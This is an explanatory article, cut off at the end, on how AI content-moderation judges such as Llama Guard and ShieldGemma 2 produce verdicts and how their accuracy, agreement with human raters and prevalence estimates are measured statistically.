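# How reliable and auditable are AI models that classify generated images and text?

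## What model-based judges do and how their verdicts can fail

Model-based judges are AI models that give verdicts on content, such as whether a picture is discriminatory, a comment is hateful, or a chatbot's answer could help someone hurt others. Some are language models, which handle text, and some are vision-language models, which also take images. Online platforms use them to moderate posts, makers of image generators use them to screen what their systems produce, and researchers use them to label far more items than they could pay people to rate. Anyone relying on such a judge needs to know whether its verdicts are right, whether it gives the same verdict each time it sees the same item, and whether someone other than the operator can check its verdicts. A good result on one of these questions is weak evidence about the other two.

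The use of models as judges spread quickly after 2023, and *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) points to hundreds of documented deployments. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) found that when GPT-4 compared chatbot answers to open-ended questions, it agreed with human voters more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other. But that study tested which of two answers people prefer, so it is weak evidence of how well models judge hateful images.

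### From content to verdict

Meta released Llama Guard, for example, as a text judge in December 2023. In *Llama Guard*, Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023) describe an input with four parts: an instruction to assess either the user's message or the chatbot's reply, a policy, the conversation, and the required output format. The policy is a numbered list of categories, with a description of what content in each may and may not do. The model answers "safe" or "unsafe", and after "unsafe" it lists the categories that the content violates.

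Behind that one word there is a number. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word (strictly, to every token, a word or piece of a word), so the operator can take the probability of "unsafe" as a score. ShieldGemma 2, an image judge from Google, works the same way. It takes an image and one policy, and the prompt asks whether the image violates the policy, Yes or No. *ShieldGemma 2* (2025) gives the formula:

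score = [exp(LL(Yes)/T) + α] / [exp(LL(Yes)/T) + exp(LL(No)/T) + 2α]

LL is the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to each answer. T and α are settings. A higher T reduces the difference between the two answers, and a higher α moves the score closer to 0.5. With T at 1 and α at 0, the score is the probability of Yes divided by the combined probability of Yes and No. For example, if the model gives Yes a probability of 0.30 and No a probability of 0.60, the score is 0.33.

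A threshold then turns the score into a decision. The judge passes this image at a threshold of 0.5 and flags it at 0.3. So how well ShieldGemma 2 performs depends on the policy, prompt and threshold as well as the model.

Some judges also produce a rationale, a stated reason for the verdict. LlavaGuard, an image judge from researchers in Darmstadt, returns a safety rating, a category and a rationale in one structured record. The image judge in *SafeVision* (Xu, Pan and colleagues, 2025) has a fast mode that gives only the label and a slower mode that adds an explanation.

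### Prompted models, guard models and moderation APIs

The simplest judge is a general-purpose model with a policy written into its prompt. It needs no training for the task, and the operator can change the rules at any time. But it is slower and costs more to run than a specialized judge. Xu and colleagues report that SafeVision runs more than 16 times faster than GPT-4o. A policy may also have little influence on a general model's verdicts. Helff, Friedrich and colleagues (2024) tested the base model for their own judge in *LlavaGuard* and found that it described the pictures well, but changing the policy had no major effect on its assessments.

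A guard model is a judge trained specifically to classify content as safe or unsafe. Inan and colleagues started from a small Llama 2 model and used part of a set of about 14,000 labelled prompts and replies. To make the model's verdicts depend on the policy, they took some unsafe examples, deleted the violated category from the prompt and changed the label to "safe". Helff and colleagues did much the same with images, declaring a category permitted and flipping the label, so that one model could serve both a country where cannabis is legal and one where it is not. This kind of training helps, but *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026), a later benchmark, found that models that spot risky content still do not consistently change their decision when the policy changes.

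The source of the training labels also matters. Helff and colleagues used human annotators for their ratings. Google's team used another model, Gemini, to label the training images for ShieldGemma 2, so ShieldGemma 2 learned to apply the policy largely as Gemini does.

A moderation API is an online service that labels or scores content without showing how it reached the result. The provider chooses the model and the policy, and the customer decides only what to do with the results. OpenAI's service returns an overall flag, plus a flag and a score between 0 and 1 for each of thirteen categories. Its *Moderation* guide shows the output for a frame from a war film, which scores 0.86 for violence and is flagged, but scores 0.38 for graphic violence and is not flagged in that category. The guide lists no thresholds. In a thread on the company's forum, *Understanding category_scores moderation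 values*, a developer reported an image that the service had flagged for violence at only 0.35. The thresholds therefore seem to differ between categories, and the one for violence is, or was, below 0.5.

### One item or two

Moderation usually means classifying a single item, while much of the research on judges concerns choosing the better of two. Zheng and colleagues call these tasks single-answer grading and pairwise comparison. They expected single-item scores to shift more than pairwise results when the underlying model changes. Pairwise comparison avoids an absolute scale, but the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of items, so 1,000 images make 499,500 pairs.

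Judges that compare pairs can also show position bias, a tendency to favour an item because of where it appears. Zheng and colleagues showed judges two very similar answers and then swapped their order. GPT-4 kept its verdict in 65% of cases and an early Claude model in 24%. The reward models (models trained to score answers) in *JudgeBench* (2024) avoid this bias by rating each answer separately, and the higher score wins. Findings of position bias do not carry over directly to moderation when a judge sees one image at a time, but they become relevant when an operator puts several images into one prompt.

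### Why "is it discriminatory?" is harder than "is there blood?"

People agree more about whether an image is violent than about whether it is discriminatory, which depends partly on things outside the image. For *Harmful Content Generation in Text-to-Image Models*, Giakoumoglou, Schinas and Papadopoulos (2026) had eight people rate 1,500 generated images, with at least four ratings per image. On a chance-corrected scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the raters' agreement was 0.85 for violence, 0.62 for stereotypes and 0.61 for hate. They attribute the gap to cultural context, coded symbols and nuanced interpretation. All eight raters had a Greek cultural background, and a more mixed group might well have agreed less.

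The share of images counted as unsafe depends heavily on the definition. These raters could call an image mildly, moderately or extremely stereotypical, and the authors counted all three as unsafe. By that definition, 43.6% of the images from prompts written to produce harmful stereotypes were unsafe. If the mild cases are counted as safe, the figure falls to 32.0%. Another part of the definition is whether an alleged stereotype is a real one in society, which *IMPLICIT-Bench* (2026) had its raters judge separately from how strongly the images showed it.

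An image's meaning also depends on its context. A swastika in a photograph of a museum case means something different from one on a banner at a rally, and Giakoumoglou and colleagues told their raters to weigh apparent intent as well as how graphic the image was. A judge that sees only the image may not have enough context. In *FVH-Bench*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested judges on images that are harmful because of what they make possible, such as forged records. Llama Guard 4 flagged 14.6% of them from the image alone and 43.0% when it also received the prompt used to generate the image.

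A judge that looks at one image at a time can miss a bias that appears only across a set. If a generator draws a man in 98 of 100 pictures of "a surgeon", such a judge could defensibly label every picture "not discriminatory". A beauty bias can't be established from a single face either, so *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias* (2026) uses collections of images. In that study, 550 American adults rated 760 generated faces and 614 photographs for attractiveness.

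Ready-made judges often don't cover hate or discrimination in images. ShieldGemma 2 has policies on sexual, dangerous and violent content but none on hate, and it classifies only single images. OpenAI's hate category applies only to text. LlavaGuard has a category for hate, humiliation and harassment, but an operator with a particular definition of discrimination will usually have to write the policy.

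### The four-cell table

In an invented example, an image generator produces 1,000 images. Several people look at each one, and their majority vote is the human reference label. That label is "discriminatory" for 100 images. A judge flags 60 of those 100 and 45 of the other 900.

| | People: discriminatory | People: not discriminatory | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge flags | 60 | 45 | 105 |
| Judge does not flag | 40 | 855 | 895 |
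| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The prevalence, the share of images that have the property, is 10%. Sensitivity, or recall, is the share of discriminatory images that the judge flags (60 out of 100, or 0.60). Specificity is the share of harmless images that it does not flag (855 out of 900, or 0.95). Precision is the share of flags that are correct (60 out of 105, or 0.57). Youden's J is sensitivity plus specificity minus one, which is 0.55 here and would be 1 for a perfect judge.

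People whom the images demean care about sensitivity, because the judge missed 40 of the 100 demeaning images, while a user whose picture was blocked cares about precision, because more than four in ten flags were wrong. Raw agreement, the share of images on which judge and people give the same label, is 91.5%, only slightly above the 90% that a judge that never flagged anything would get. Researchers therefore prefer measures that correct for chance, such as Youden's J, on which a judge that never flags scores 0.

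Precision also changes with prevalence, even when the judge stays the same. If the same judge classifies 10,000 images, of which 100 are discriminatory, it still catches 60 but wrongly flags 5% of the other 9,900, or 495, so its precision falls to 0.11. Google reports a precision of 87.6% and a recall of 89.7% for ShieldGemma 2 on sexual content, but 39% of the images in the test set were violations. These figures imply that the judge wrongly flags about 8% of harmless images. On a service where 1% of images are violations, only about one flag in ten would be correct.

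### Thresholds and AUC

The table shows the judge's results at one threshold. At a lower threshold, the judge might flag 80 of the discriminatory images and 180 of the others. Sensitivity would rise to 0.80, but specificity would fall to 0.80 and precision to 0.31. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much harm a missed image does compared with a wrongly blocked one, which can't be determined by measuring the judge.

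AUC measures how well the judge's scores separate discriminatory images from harmless ones, without fixing a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen discriminatory image scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, with a tie counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ordering gives 1. If the judge gave only yes-or-no verdicts, its AUC would be the average of sensitivity and specificity, which is 0.775 in the example. Using the full scores usually gives a higher AUC.

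A high AUC means that a good threshold may exist, but the operator can still choose a bad one. Even a good threshold can become unsuitable when the model changes. OpenAI warns customers that it plans to keep upgrading the model behind its service, so policies that rely on the scores may need recalibration.

### Reliability, validity and auditability

Reliability is how consistent a judge's verdicts are when nothing relevant has changed. Validity is how well the verdicts reflect the property they are supposed to measure. Auditability is how well someone other than the operator can check, explain or predict the verdicts.

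Reliability is the easiest to get without the others. OpenAI's service gives a racist cartoon with no accompanying text a hate score of 0 every time, because the hate category does not support images. The score is perfectly repeatable but carries no information about hate. Norman and colleagues found a less obvious case among 21 judges of chatbot answers. Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash both scored above 0.95 for repeating their own verdicts, but both had a marked position bias, with the share of wins for one position 19 and 12.5 percentage points away from an even split, respectively. A judge can hardly be valid without being reliable. If it gives opposite verdicts on the same image under the same policy, one of them is wrong, so poor reliability limits validity.

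A judge can be easy to audit and still make many mistakes. Anyone can download gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of text-only guard models, supply a policy and read the reasoning that leads to each label. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports that the larger model's accuracy was 46.3% on a hard test, where an answer counts only if the labels under several policies are all correct. A closed service might do better on the same texts, but an outsider couldn't see why or know whether it would still do so next month.

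### What an auditor can get hold of

Writers on AI audits distinguish black-box, grey-box and white-box access. With black-box access, an auditor sends inputs to a model and studies its outputs. White-box access includes the model's weights, the numbers set by training, and grey-box access lies somewhere between. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) adds "outside-the-box" access to such things as documentation, training data and internal test results. The term "grey-box" is vague. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, give access to a model's log probabilities as an example, while Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, use the term for access to logs and system prompts. For a model that judges content, it is clearer to list what the auditor can access.

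| Access to | What it lets an auditor do |
|---|---|
| Outputs only | Fill in the four-cell table, repeat inputs, change one feature and compare verdicts |
| Scores | Compute AUC, find near misses, try other thresholds |
| Policy text | Tell a badly applied rule from a bad rule |
| Logs | See what the judge did with real content, and under which settings |
| Weights | Rerun the same model later and study its internals |

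Having one kind of access does not imply having the others. A researcher can have the weights of Llama Guard without knowing which policy or threshold a platform uses with it. Cen and Alur argue that auditors should have black-box access at the very least, because the evidence it produces definitely comes from the system being tested. They concede that this access cannot reveal what the developers intended or whether they followed good practice.

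OpenAI's moderation service gives outsiders outputs, scores and a sentence or two of policy for each category. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) also describes the training data in general terms and gives test results by category, but only for text, so a customer who wants to know how well the service handles images has to test it. The results of that test can go out of date. Dehghantanha and Homayoun point out that a provider can update a model silently, and then nobody outside can reproduce the earlier verdicts. They advise investigators with black-box access to keep the inputs and outputs together with the time and the version of the service.

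## How agreement with human raters is measured

Raw agreement is nearly the same for the judge in the four-cell table as for one that never flags anything. Statisticians have proposed several coefficients that subtract the agreement expected by chance. These coefficients define chance agreement differently, and for this one table they range from 0.54 to 0.90.

### What counts as chance

Raw agreement in the example is (60 + 855) / 1,000 = 0.915. Many of the corrected coefficients have the same form:

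coefficient = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the raters agreed as often as the chance model predicts. The expected agreement is calculated, not observed. Menzner and Leidner (2026) stress in *Multi-Label Agreement* that it depends on a model of how raters would assign labels if there were no real agreement, and the coefficients use different models.

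Cohen's kappa is the usual choice for two raters who each give one label per item. It calculates chance agreement by assuming that each rater flags items at random, at their own observed rate. The people flag 10% of the images and the judge flags 10.5%, so by chance both would flag 0.100 × 0.105 = 1.05% of them and both would pass 0.900 × 0.895 = 80.55%. The expected agreement is therefore 0.816. The observed agreement is 0.915, so kappa is (0.915 − 0.816) / (1 − 0.816) = 0.54, which means the judge achieves a little over half of the possible agreement beyond chance.

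Krippendorff's alpha works with disagreement instead:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / expected disagreement)

Alpha's chance model pools all the labels, from both the people and the judge, and draws pairs at random. Here the pool holds 2,000 labels, and a share p = 0.1025 of them are "discriminatory", so two random labels differ with probability of about 2p(1 − p) = 0.184. The observed disagreement is 0.085, which makes alpha 0.54. Alpha nearly equals kappa here because the judge and the people flag at nearly the same rate. When their rates differ, alpha is lower than kappa.

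Gwet's AC1 has the first form, but its expected agreement is 2p(1 − p), which alpha uses as expected *disagreement*. AC1 assumes that raters guess only on some items, and that guessing is common when the labels split evenly and rare when one label dominates. In the example, the expected agreement is 0.184, so AC1 is (0.915 − 0.184) / (1 − 0.184), or 0.90. A simpler variant, PABAK (prevalence-adjusted bias-adjusted kappa), fixes the expected agreement at 0.5, as if the raters tossed coins, and gives 0.83.

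The judge that never flags anything has a kappa of 0, because its raw and expected agreement are both 0.90. But its AC1 is 0.89, almost the same as for the judge that finds 60 of the 100 discriminatory images. Menzner and Leidner warn that AC1 can be positive even when raters label independently of each other at the same skewed rate. For example, two raters who each flag a random 10% of the images agree on 82% of them, and their AC1 is 0.78.

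Many researchers prefer AC1 for skewed data. *Query-Document Dense Vectors for LLM Relevance Judgment Bias Analysis* (2026), which compares AI and human ratings of search results, uses it because kappa "collapses" when one label dominates. In *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), a study of AI harms discussed on social media, kappa fell to 0.000 where one annotator had given every item the dominant label. The study attributes this to a known paradox of kappa and takes the high AC1 and raw agreement as evidence of strong reliability. That seems too generous, because an annotator who gives every item the same label may be right about nearly all of them but has not shown any ability to tell them apart. A kappa of 0 reflects this fairly well.

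Menzner and Leidner cite simulations in which AC1 varied less from sample to sample than several versions of kappa. They also cite a warning that replacing kappa with AC1 changes the quantity being estimated, and they advise against choosing a coefficient after seeing which one looks best. AC1 is a poor main measure for a judge that has to find rare harmful images, because a judge can score very well on it without finding any.

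### The same judge at a lower prevalence

Kappa has its own problem, since it depends on how common the harmful content is. The table gives the coefficients for the same judge at three levels of prevalence, with its sensitivity and specificity unchanged. The 1% row is the earlier case of 10,000 images.

| | Raw agreement | Kappa | Alpha | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge, prevalence 50% | 0.775 | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.56 |
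| Judge, prevalence 10% | 0.915 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.90 |
| Judge, prevalence 1% | 0.947 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.94 |
| Never flags, prevalence 10% | 0.900 | 0 | −0.05 | 0.89 |
| Never flags, prevalence 1% | 0.990 | 0 | −0.005 | 0.99 |

When the prevalence of discriminatory images falls from 10% to 1%, raw agreement and AC1 rise for the same judge, while kappa falls by two thirds. Raw agreement rises because the judge is better at passing harmless images than at catching discriminatory ones, and a larger share of the images is now harmless. The agreement expected by chance in kappa rises even faster, from 0.816 to 0.936. At 1%, agreement can therefore exceed chance by at most 0.064, and the judge's exceeds it by 0.011. In AC1, the expected agreement falls from 0.184 to 0.063. At 1% prevalence, the judge that never flags an image even has a higher AC1 than the one that catches some discriminatory images.

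A little algebra shows what kappa depends on. If π is the prevalence, q the share of images that the judge flags and J its Youden's J, then

kappa = 2π(1 − π)J / [π(1 − q) + q(1 − π)]

At a prevalence of 50%, kappa equals J, which is 0.55 here. As π approaches zero, the numerator also approaches zero but the denominator does not, because the judge still wrongly flags 5% of the harmless images. So for any judge that makes some false alarms, kappa falls towards zero as harmful content becomes rare.

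AC1 also depends on prevalence, though some descriptions obscure this. *Fine-Tuning A Large Language Model for Systematic Review Screening* (2026) describes the chance term of AC1 as independent of how often raters use each label, but the term's formula, 2p(1 − p), depends on that frequency. *When Multi-LLM Agreement Misses Shared Errors* (2026) gives a real example in which four AI systems looked for debt covenants in company filings. A change in the rule for which documents counted raised the estimated prevalence from about 22% to about 25%. Kappa then rose in all six pairs of systems and AC1 fell in all six, though no change exceeded 0.016.

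This makes it risky to compare kappas across studies. The same judge could get a kappa of 0.54 on a test set with 10% discriminatory images and 0.17 on a random sample of a platform's uploads. Comparing two judges on the same images is safer, because the prevalence is the same for both. Comparing across studies requires the four-cell table, or at least the sensitivity, specificity and prevalence. Menzner and Leidner recommend choosing the main coefficient in advance and reporting it with the raw agreement, the prevalence of each label and at least one alternative coefficient. They also suggest looking at agreement on positive and negative labels separately. In the running example, the positive agreement (twice the number of images that both sides flag, divided by the total number of flags from both) is 120 / 205, or 0.59, and the equivalent for negative labels is 0.95.

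The same effect undermines fixed cut-offs. Under a common convention that no theorem supports, an alpha of at least 0.80 is good, and one between 0.67 and 0.80 allows tentative conclusions. A better judge than the one in the example, with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95, would reach an alpha of 0.85 on a balanced test set, above the stricter cut-off, but only 0.24 at a prevalence of 1%, well below the looser one. The harm from errors also varies by use, so an alpha of 0.70 may be enough for spotting a trend across thousands of images but far too low for banning a user.

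### More raters, ordered scales and several labels

Cohen's kappa measures agreement between two raters, or between a judge and a majority label. Fleiss' kappa handles more than two raters, such as five people who each rate every image. It pools their labels to estimate chance agreement and needs the same number of ratings for every item. Krippendorff's alpha estimates chance agreement in much the same way, but it also works when some ratings are missing, which is common when crowd workers each rate only a few images.

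Alpha can also account for the size of a disagreement. On a scale of "not", "mildly", "moderately" and "extremely" stereotypical, ordinary kappa counts a disagreement between "mildly" and "moderately" the same as one between "not" and "extremely". Alpha lets the researcher define a distance between ratings. If the distance is the squared difference, a three-step disagreement counts nine times as much as a one-step disagreement. Weighted versions of kappa do something similar, but skewed labels remain a problem. *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), a study of AI systems that extract legal reasoning from court judgments, describes how weighted kappa can swing widely and even turn negative when almost all ratings fall into one category.

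Rank correlation, such as Spearman's rho or Kendall's tau, suits a judge that gives scores. It measures how closely the judge's ordering of the images matches the human raters' ordering. This is useful for deciding which images a moderator should review first, but it ignores the level of the scores. A judge that rates every image one point higher than the human raters do has a perfect rank correlation and may still flag too many images at a fixed threshold.

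Moderation services often return several labels at once, which can also inflate agreement. Menzner and Leidner illustrate this with the drawing that looks like either a rabbit or a duck. Two people may disagree about which one they see, but both will say there is no horse, cow or sheep. Adding more irrelevant animals to the list raises their average agreement. In the same way, a judge with thirteen harm categories can agree with people on 95% of labels because most categories apply to almost none of the images. Agreement that something is absent sometimes matters, as when engineers check an aircraft for defects, but a separate figure for each category is still more informative than the average.

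### When the raters have good reason to disagree

All of these coefficients use the human label as the standard, but people often disagree about discrimination without anyone being mistaken. The usual solution is a majority vote, which gives the same label to an image that five out of five raters find discriminatory and one that three out of five do. On the second image, no single label can agree with more than 60% of the raters.

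Alternatively, researchers can compare the full distribution of labels with the judge's probabilities, or with the spread of its answers over repeated runs. A judge that gives the second image a 60% probability of being discriminatory then scores better than one that gives it 99%. This approach needs more ratings per image, because five votes give only a rough estimate of the share of a population that would object. It also does not settle which population matters. If a cartoon mocks a small minority, most randomly chosen raters may see nothing wrong with it, even though most members of that minority would object. Recruiting more raters from the same pool makes the estimate more precise but does not solve this problem.

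Some disagreement comes from the question itself. *A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy* distinguishes ambiguity, where the rater has too little context to know what a speaker meant, from vagueness, where a concept such as "stereotype" is poorly defined.

Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, studied what happens when a rater considers more than one answer reasonable but has to choose one. Suppose that the human raters and the AI judge have the same view of all 1,000 images and regard 200 of them as borderline. If the people answer "no" when in doubt and the judge answers "yes", their raw agreement is 80%. Two raters can also choose the same answer despite having different views, if only one of them would also have accepted the other answer.

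Guerdan and colleagues propose asking raters for every answer they consider reasonable, called a response set. For each image, the researcher then compares the share of people whose set includes "yes" with the share of the judge's repeated answers that include it. They tested this on 11 rating tasks, including toxicity and factual consistency, with 9 commercial models. They selected the best judge by various agreement measures and checked how well it filtered content and estimated how common a property was. Judges selected in the standard way performed up to 31% worse than those selected by response sets.

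That figure depends on an assumption about how often a person who answered "no" would also have accepted "yes". The team did not know this rate because the existing datasets held only forced choices, so they tried a range of values based on how the models behaved. When the rate was low, the best standard measure did almost as well as the team's own, but the gap widened at around 0.2 to 0.3. The size of the problem for judgements of discriminatory images therefore depends on how often people would accept either answer, which researchers would have to measure.

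A study can easily add a clearly defined "maybe" option or ask raters for response sets. For studies that already have forced-choice ratings, Guerdan and colleagues found that collecting both forced choices and response sets for 100 items recovered most of the benefit. Where that is impossible, they recommend comparing distributions of labels instead of majority votes.

### Can the model replace a rater?

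The raters of hateful images in Giakoumoglou and colleagues' study reached an alpha of only about 0.61 with each other, so it would be unreasonable to expect a judge to reach 0.90 on such a task. Agreement between people is therefore a better benchmark than a fixed cut-off, but the comparison is unfair if people are scored against each other and the judge is scored against their majority vote. Suppose that half of the images are discriminatory and that each person and the judge are right 90% of the time, with independent errors. Two people then have a kappa of 0.64 with each other. The judge has a kappa of 0.76 with the majority vote of three people, even though it is no more accurate than they are, because the vote cancels out some of their errors.

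Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) avoid this in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* by giving the model and each rater the same task. The test leaves out one rater at a time. For each item, it checks whether the model matches the remaining raters at least as well as the left-out rater does, and vice versa. The model beats the left-out rater if the share of items where it does at least as well is significantly higher than the rater's share minus an allowance for the lower cost of the model's labels. They set the allowance at 0.1 for crowd workers, 0.15 for skilled raters and 0.2 for experts. The model passes if it beats at least half of the raters after a correction for running several tests.

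The test needs at least three raters and usually 50 to 100 items. Calderon and colleagues applied it to six models and ten datasets, and at least one model passed on nine of the datasets with some kind of prompt. Results varied a lot within tasks. For photographs of skin lesions, the models passed on colour features but struggled with asymmetry and irregular borders. Passing on one kind of visual judgement is therefore poor evidence of passing on another, and a model that matches people at recognizing weapons may still be bad at recognizing stereotypes.

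Calderon's test requires the same people to rate all the items, which large labelling projects rarely arrange. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026) remove this requirement in *AltRA-Test*. Their procedure repeatedly draws a random sample of items and three human labels for each, replaces one of the three with the model's label, and recalculates Krippendorff's alpha. The model passes if the mixed panel is not significantly less consistent than the human one, within a margin of

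margin = 0.1 × (1 − alpha among the people)

for panels of three. With a human alpha of 0.61, replacing one rater in three may lower alpha by about 0.04. With 0.85, the margin is only 0.015. The statistical requirement is strict in both cases, because the test has to rule out a larger loss with 95% confidence.

Omar and colleagues tested 18 models, including recent ones from Google and OpenAI, on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. Models passed in 71 of 201 combinations with the default prompt, and in 95 with the best prompt for each model. No model passed on a dataset of hate speech with the default prompt. One image dataset has known correct labels, so it can be used to check the test itself. Of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as a typical person, eight passed, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did. The images are simple photographs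 of objects such as aeroplanes and cats, so this check can't show that the test works equally well for contested judgements.

When agreement among human raters is low, the test is easier to pass and passing is less meaningful. In simulations, a model that answered at random began to pass once the human alpha fell below 0.1, and Omar and colleagues recommend using the test only when it is above 0.2. This rules out some common image tasks, such as judging which generated image people prefer, where the human alpha was 0.12 in their two datasets.

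A model can also pass overall but fail for one group of people. One dataset contains safety ratings of chatbot conversations by raters from 13 overlapping demographic groups. Four models passed with their best prompts when all the raters were pooled. When the researchers tested each group separately, only one model passed for every group, and the other three failed for Latinx raters. For judgements about discrimination, separate tests seem more important than the pooled result. They also cost more, since each group needs at least three ratings per item. Even separate tests would not reveal an error that the model shares with all the raters.

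### When a reliability figure describes the images

Human labels are expensive, and some researchers have turned to statistics that seem to measure a judge without them. These come from classical test theory, which psychologists developed for exams. An exam has many questions, and if the students who do well on one question also tend to do well on the others, the exam has high internal consistency. A judge that works through a checklist produces a similar grid, with images or texts in place of students and checklist items in place of questions. For yes-or-no items the standard statistic is KR-20:

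KR-20 = K / (K − 1) × [1 − (sum of p(1 − p) over all items) / (variance of the total scores)]

K is the number of checklist items, and p is the share of responses that satisfy a given item. Cronbach's alpha extends the same idea to other scales. It is unrelated to Krippendorff's alpha.

The KR-20 formula has no term for the judge. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (Zhu, 2026) shows why this matters with 210 short science answers, assembled from known statements so that the correct verdict on each of ten checklist items was certain. Claude Haiku 4.5 acted as the judge and gave usable output for 180 answers. It was wrong on 4.72% of the items. KR-20 was 0.5223 for the judge's verdicts and 0.5231 for the correct ones. A judge that made no errors would therefore have received almost the same value, so 0.52 can't be read as the judge's reliability.

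KR-20 depends mostly on how much the answers differ from each other. In simulations with the error rate held at 4.72%, Zhu raised it from 0.01 to 0.68 by making the answers more varied in quality. If the judge's errors had been independent, KR-20 would have been about 0.47, but they clustered within certain questions and answers, which raised it. Zhu acknowledges that the near-perfect match with the correct verdicts was therefore partly luck. As with the effect of prevalence on kappa, the choice of items can change KR-20 even when the judge stays the same.

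Two other statistics in the study can be mistaken for the accuracy of pass-or-fail decisions. The dependability index is a ratio of squared distances from the pass mark, and it was between 0.54 and 0.68 for the error-free verdicts. Livingston–Lewis accuracy treats the checklist as a random sample from a longer list and estimates whether a response would still pass on the full list. It was between 0.75 and 0.85 for the same verdicts. The real judge's pass-or-fail decisions were correct 90% to 96% of the time, depending on the pass mark, so reading either statistic as accuracy would have understated the judge's accuracy here.

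Zhu tested one judge on artificial science answers, but the argument about KR-20 follows from the formula, so it also applies to a checklist for discriminatory images. A set that mixes harmless landscapes with crude racist caricatures will tend to produce a high KR-20, and a set of subtle cases will tend to produce a low one. Zhu recommends also calculating each statistic on the correct labels, where they exist, to see what a perfect judge would score. Without such labels, a researcher can reword the judge's instructions and measure how much the verdicts change, which gives some indication of the judge's consistency but not its accuracy.

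The study's most useful figures were plain error rates. The judge accepted 10.4% of the statements that were absent from an answer and rejected 0.1% of those that were present. Of its 85 errors, 25 fell on five of the 130 checklist lines. Its total scores had a correlation of 0.92 with the correct ones, which does not reveal that nearly all of its errors came from accepting absent statements.

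## Estimating how much harmful content there is from an imperfect judge

Campaign groups, journalists and platforms also use judges to count harmful content. For *A Home for Hate*, the campaign group Center for Countering Digital Hate and the Jewish Council for Public Affairs had GPT-4o classify 1.1 million posts on X that contained keywords relating to antisemitism. The report's headline figure is the 679,584 posts that the model labelled antisemitic. The researchers compared the model's labels with their own on 5,000 posts and reported an F1 score, an average of precision and recall, of 0.85. They acknowledge that not all flagged posts are antisemitic.

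The true number equals the number of flags multiplied by precision and divided by recall, so it could be lower or higher than the number of flags. An F1 of 0.85 could mean a precision of 0.75 and a recall of 0.98, in which case about 520,000 of the posts were antisemitic. Swapping the two values would leave F1 unchanged but raise the number to about 890,000. Some studies of attacks on chatbots multiply by precision alone, which removes the false alarms but does not add back the misses.

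### From the flagged share to the true share

Let θ be the prevalence and p the share of items that the judge flags. Some flags fall on harmful items and the rest on harmless ones, so

p = θ × sensitivity + (1 − θ) × (1 − specificity)

For the judge in the four-cell table, this gives a flagged share of 0.10 × 0.60 + 0.90 × 0.05 = 0.105, or 10.5%. This is close to the true 10% because the 45 false alarms happen to roughly offset the 40 misses. If 1% of the images were discriminatory, the same judge would flag 5.6%, and if 50% were, it would flag 32.5%. The flagged share overestimates any prevalence below about 11% and underestimates any prevalence above that.

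False alarms distort the estimate most when the harm is rare. In *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026) describe a Pinterest system that estimates each day what share of views went to content that breaks a given policy. They calculate that if the true share is 0.1%, a false-alarm rate of 0.1% roughly doubles the estimate, while missing a tenth of the violations lowers it by only a tenth. They therefore write the LLM's prompts mainly to avoid false alarms, and they treat a sudden rise in the measured rate as suspect until someone has checked it.

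Solving the equation for θ gives the Rogan-Gladen estimator, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

θ = (p + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The denominator is Youden's J. In the running example, the estimate is (0.105 + 0.95 − 1) / 0.55 = 0.10, the true prevalence. The correction applies only to the total and does not identify which of the 105 flags are wrong, so it does not help a user whose picture the judge has blocked.

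The match is exact here because the error rates come from the same 1,000 images. In practice, researchers estimate them from a calibration set, a sample that both people and the judge have labelled, and a poor estimate can produce impossible results. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), a study of AI systems that recommend products and films, estimated the specificity for one catalogue from three labels, and three of the four corrected rates were below zero. A corrected rate is negative whenever the judge flags a smaller share of items than its estimated false-alarm rate.

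The correction also fails when a judge flags nothing, as happened on one dataset in *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of judges that look for mistakes by customer-service agents. When a judge with a sensitivity of about 0.2 does flag something, the correction is large but imprecise. A flagged share of 10% would mean a true share of 29% to 56%, depending on the exact error rates. The study gives this range only as an order of magnitude.

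### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference (PPI), a newer method, does not need sensitivity or specificity. The researcher takes the judge's average over all the items and subtracts its average error on the calibration set:

estimate = flagged share − average of (judge's label − human label)

Suppose people label a random 200 of the images and call 20 discriminatory. The judge flags 12 of those 20 and 9 of the others. That is 21 in total, one more than people did, so its average error is 0.5 percentage points. Subtracting this from the judge's 10.5% gives 10%.

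A refinement called PPI++ starts from the human labels and uses the judge only to adjust them:

estimate = human average + λ × (flagged share overall − flagged share in the calibration set)

The weight λ depends on how informative the judge is. The method is ordinary PPI when λ is 1 and uses only the human labels when λ is 0. Even if the judge is useless, the estimate is therefore no worse than one based on the human labels alone, apart from small errors in choosing λ.

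Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) proved in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that in large samples PPI has a lower variance than Rogan-Gladen unless the judge is perfect, and that PPI++ with the best λ does at least as well as PPI. If the judge has labelled so many images that the flagged share is known almost exactly, their formulas give the following values for the running example.

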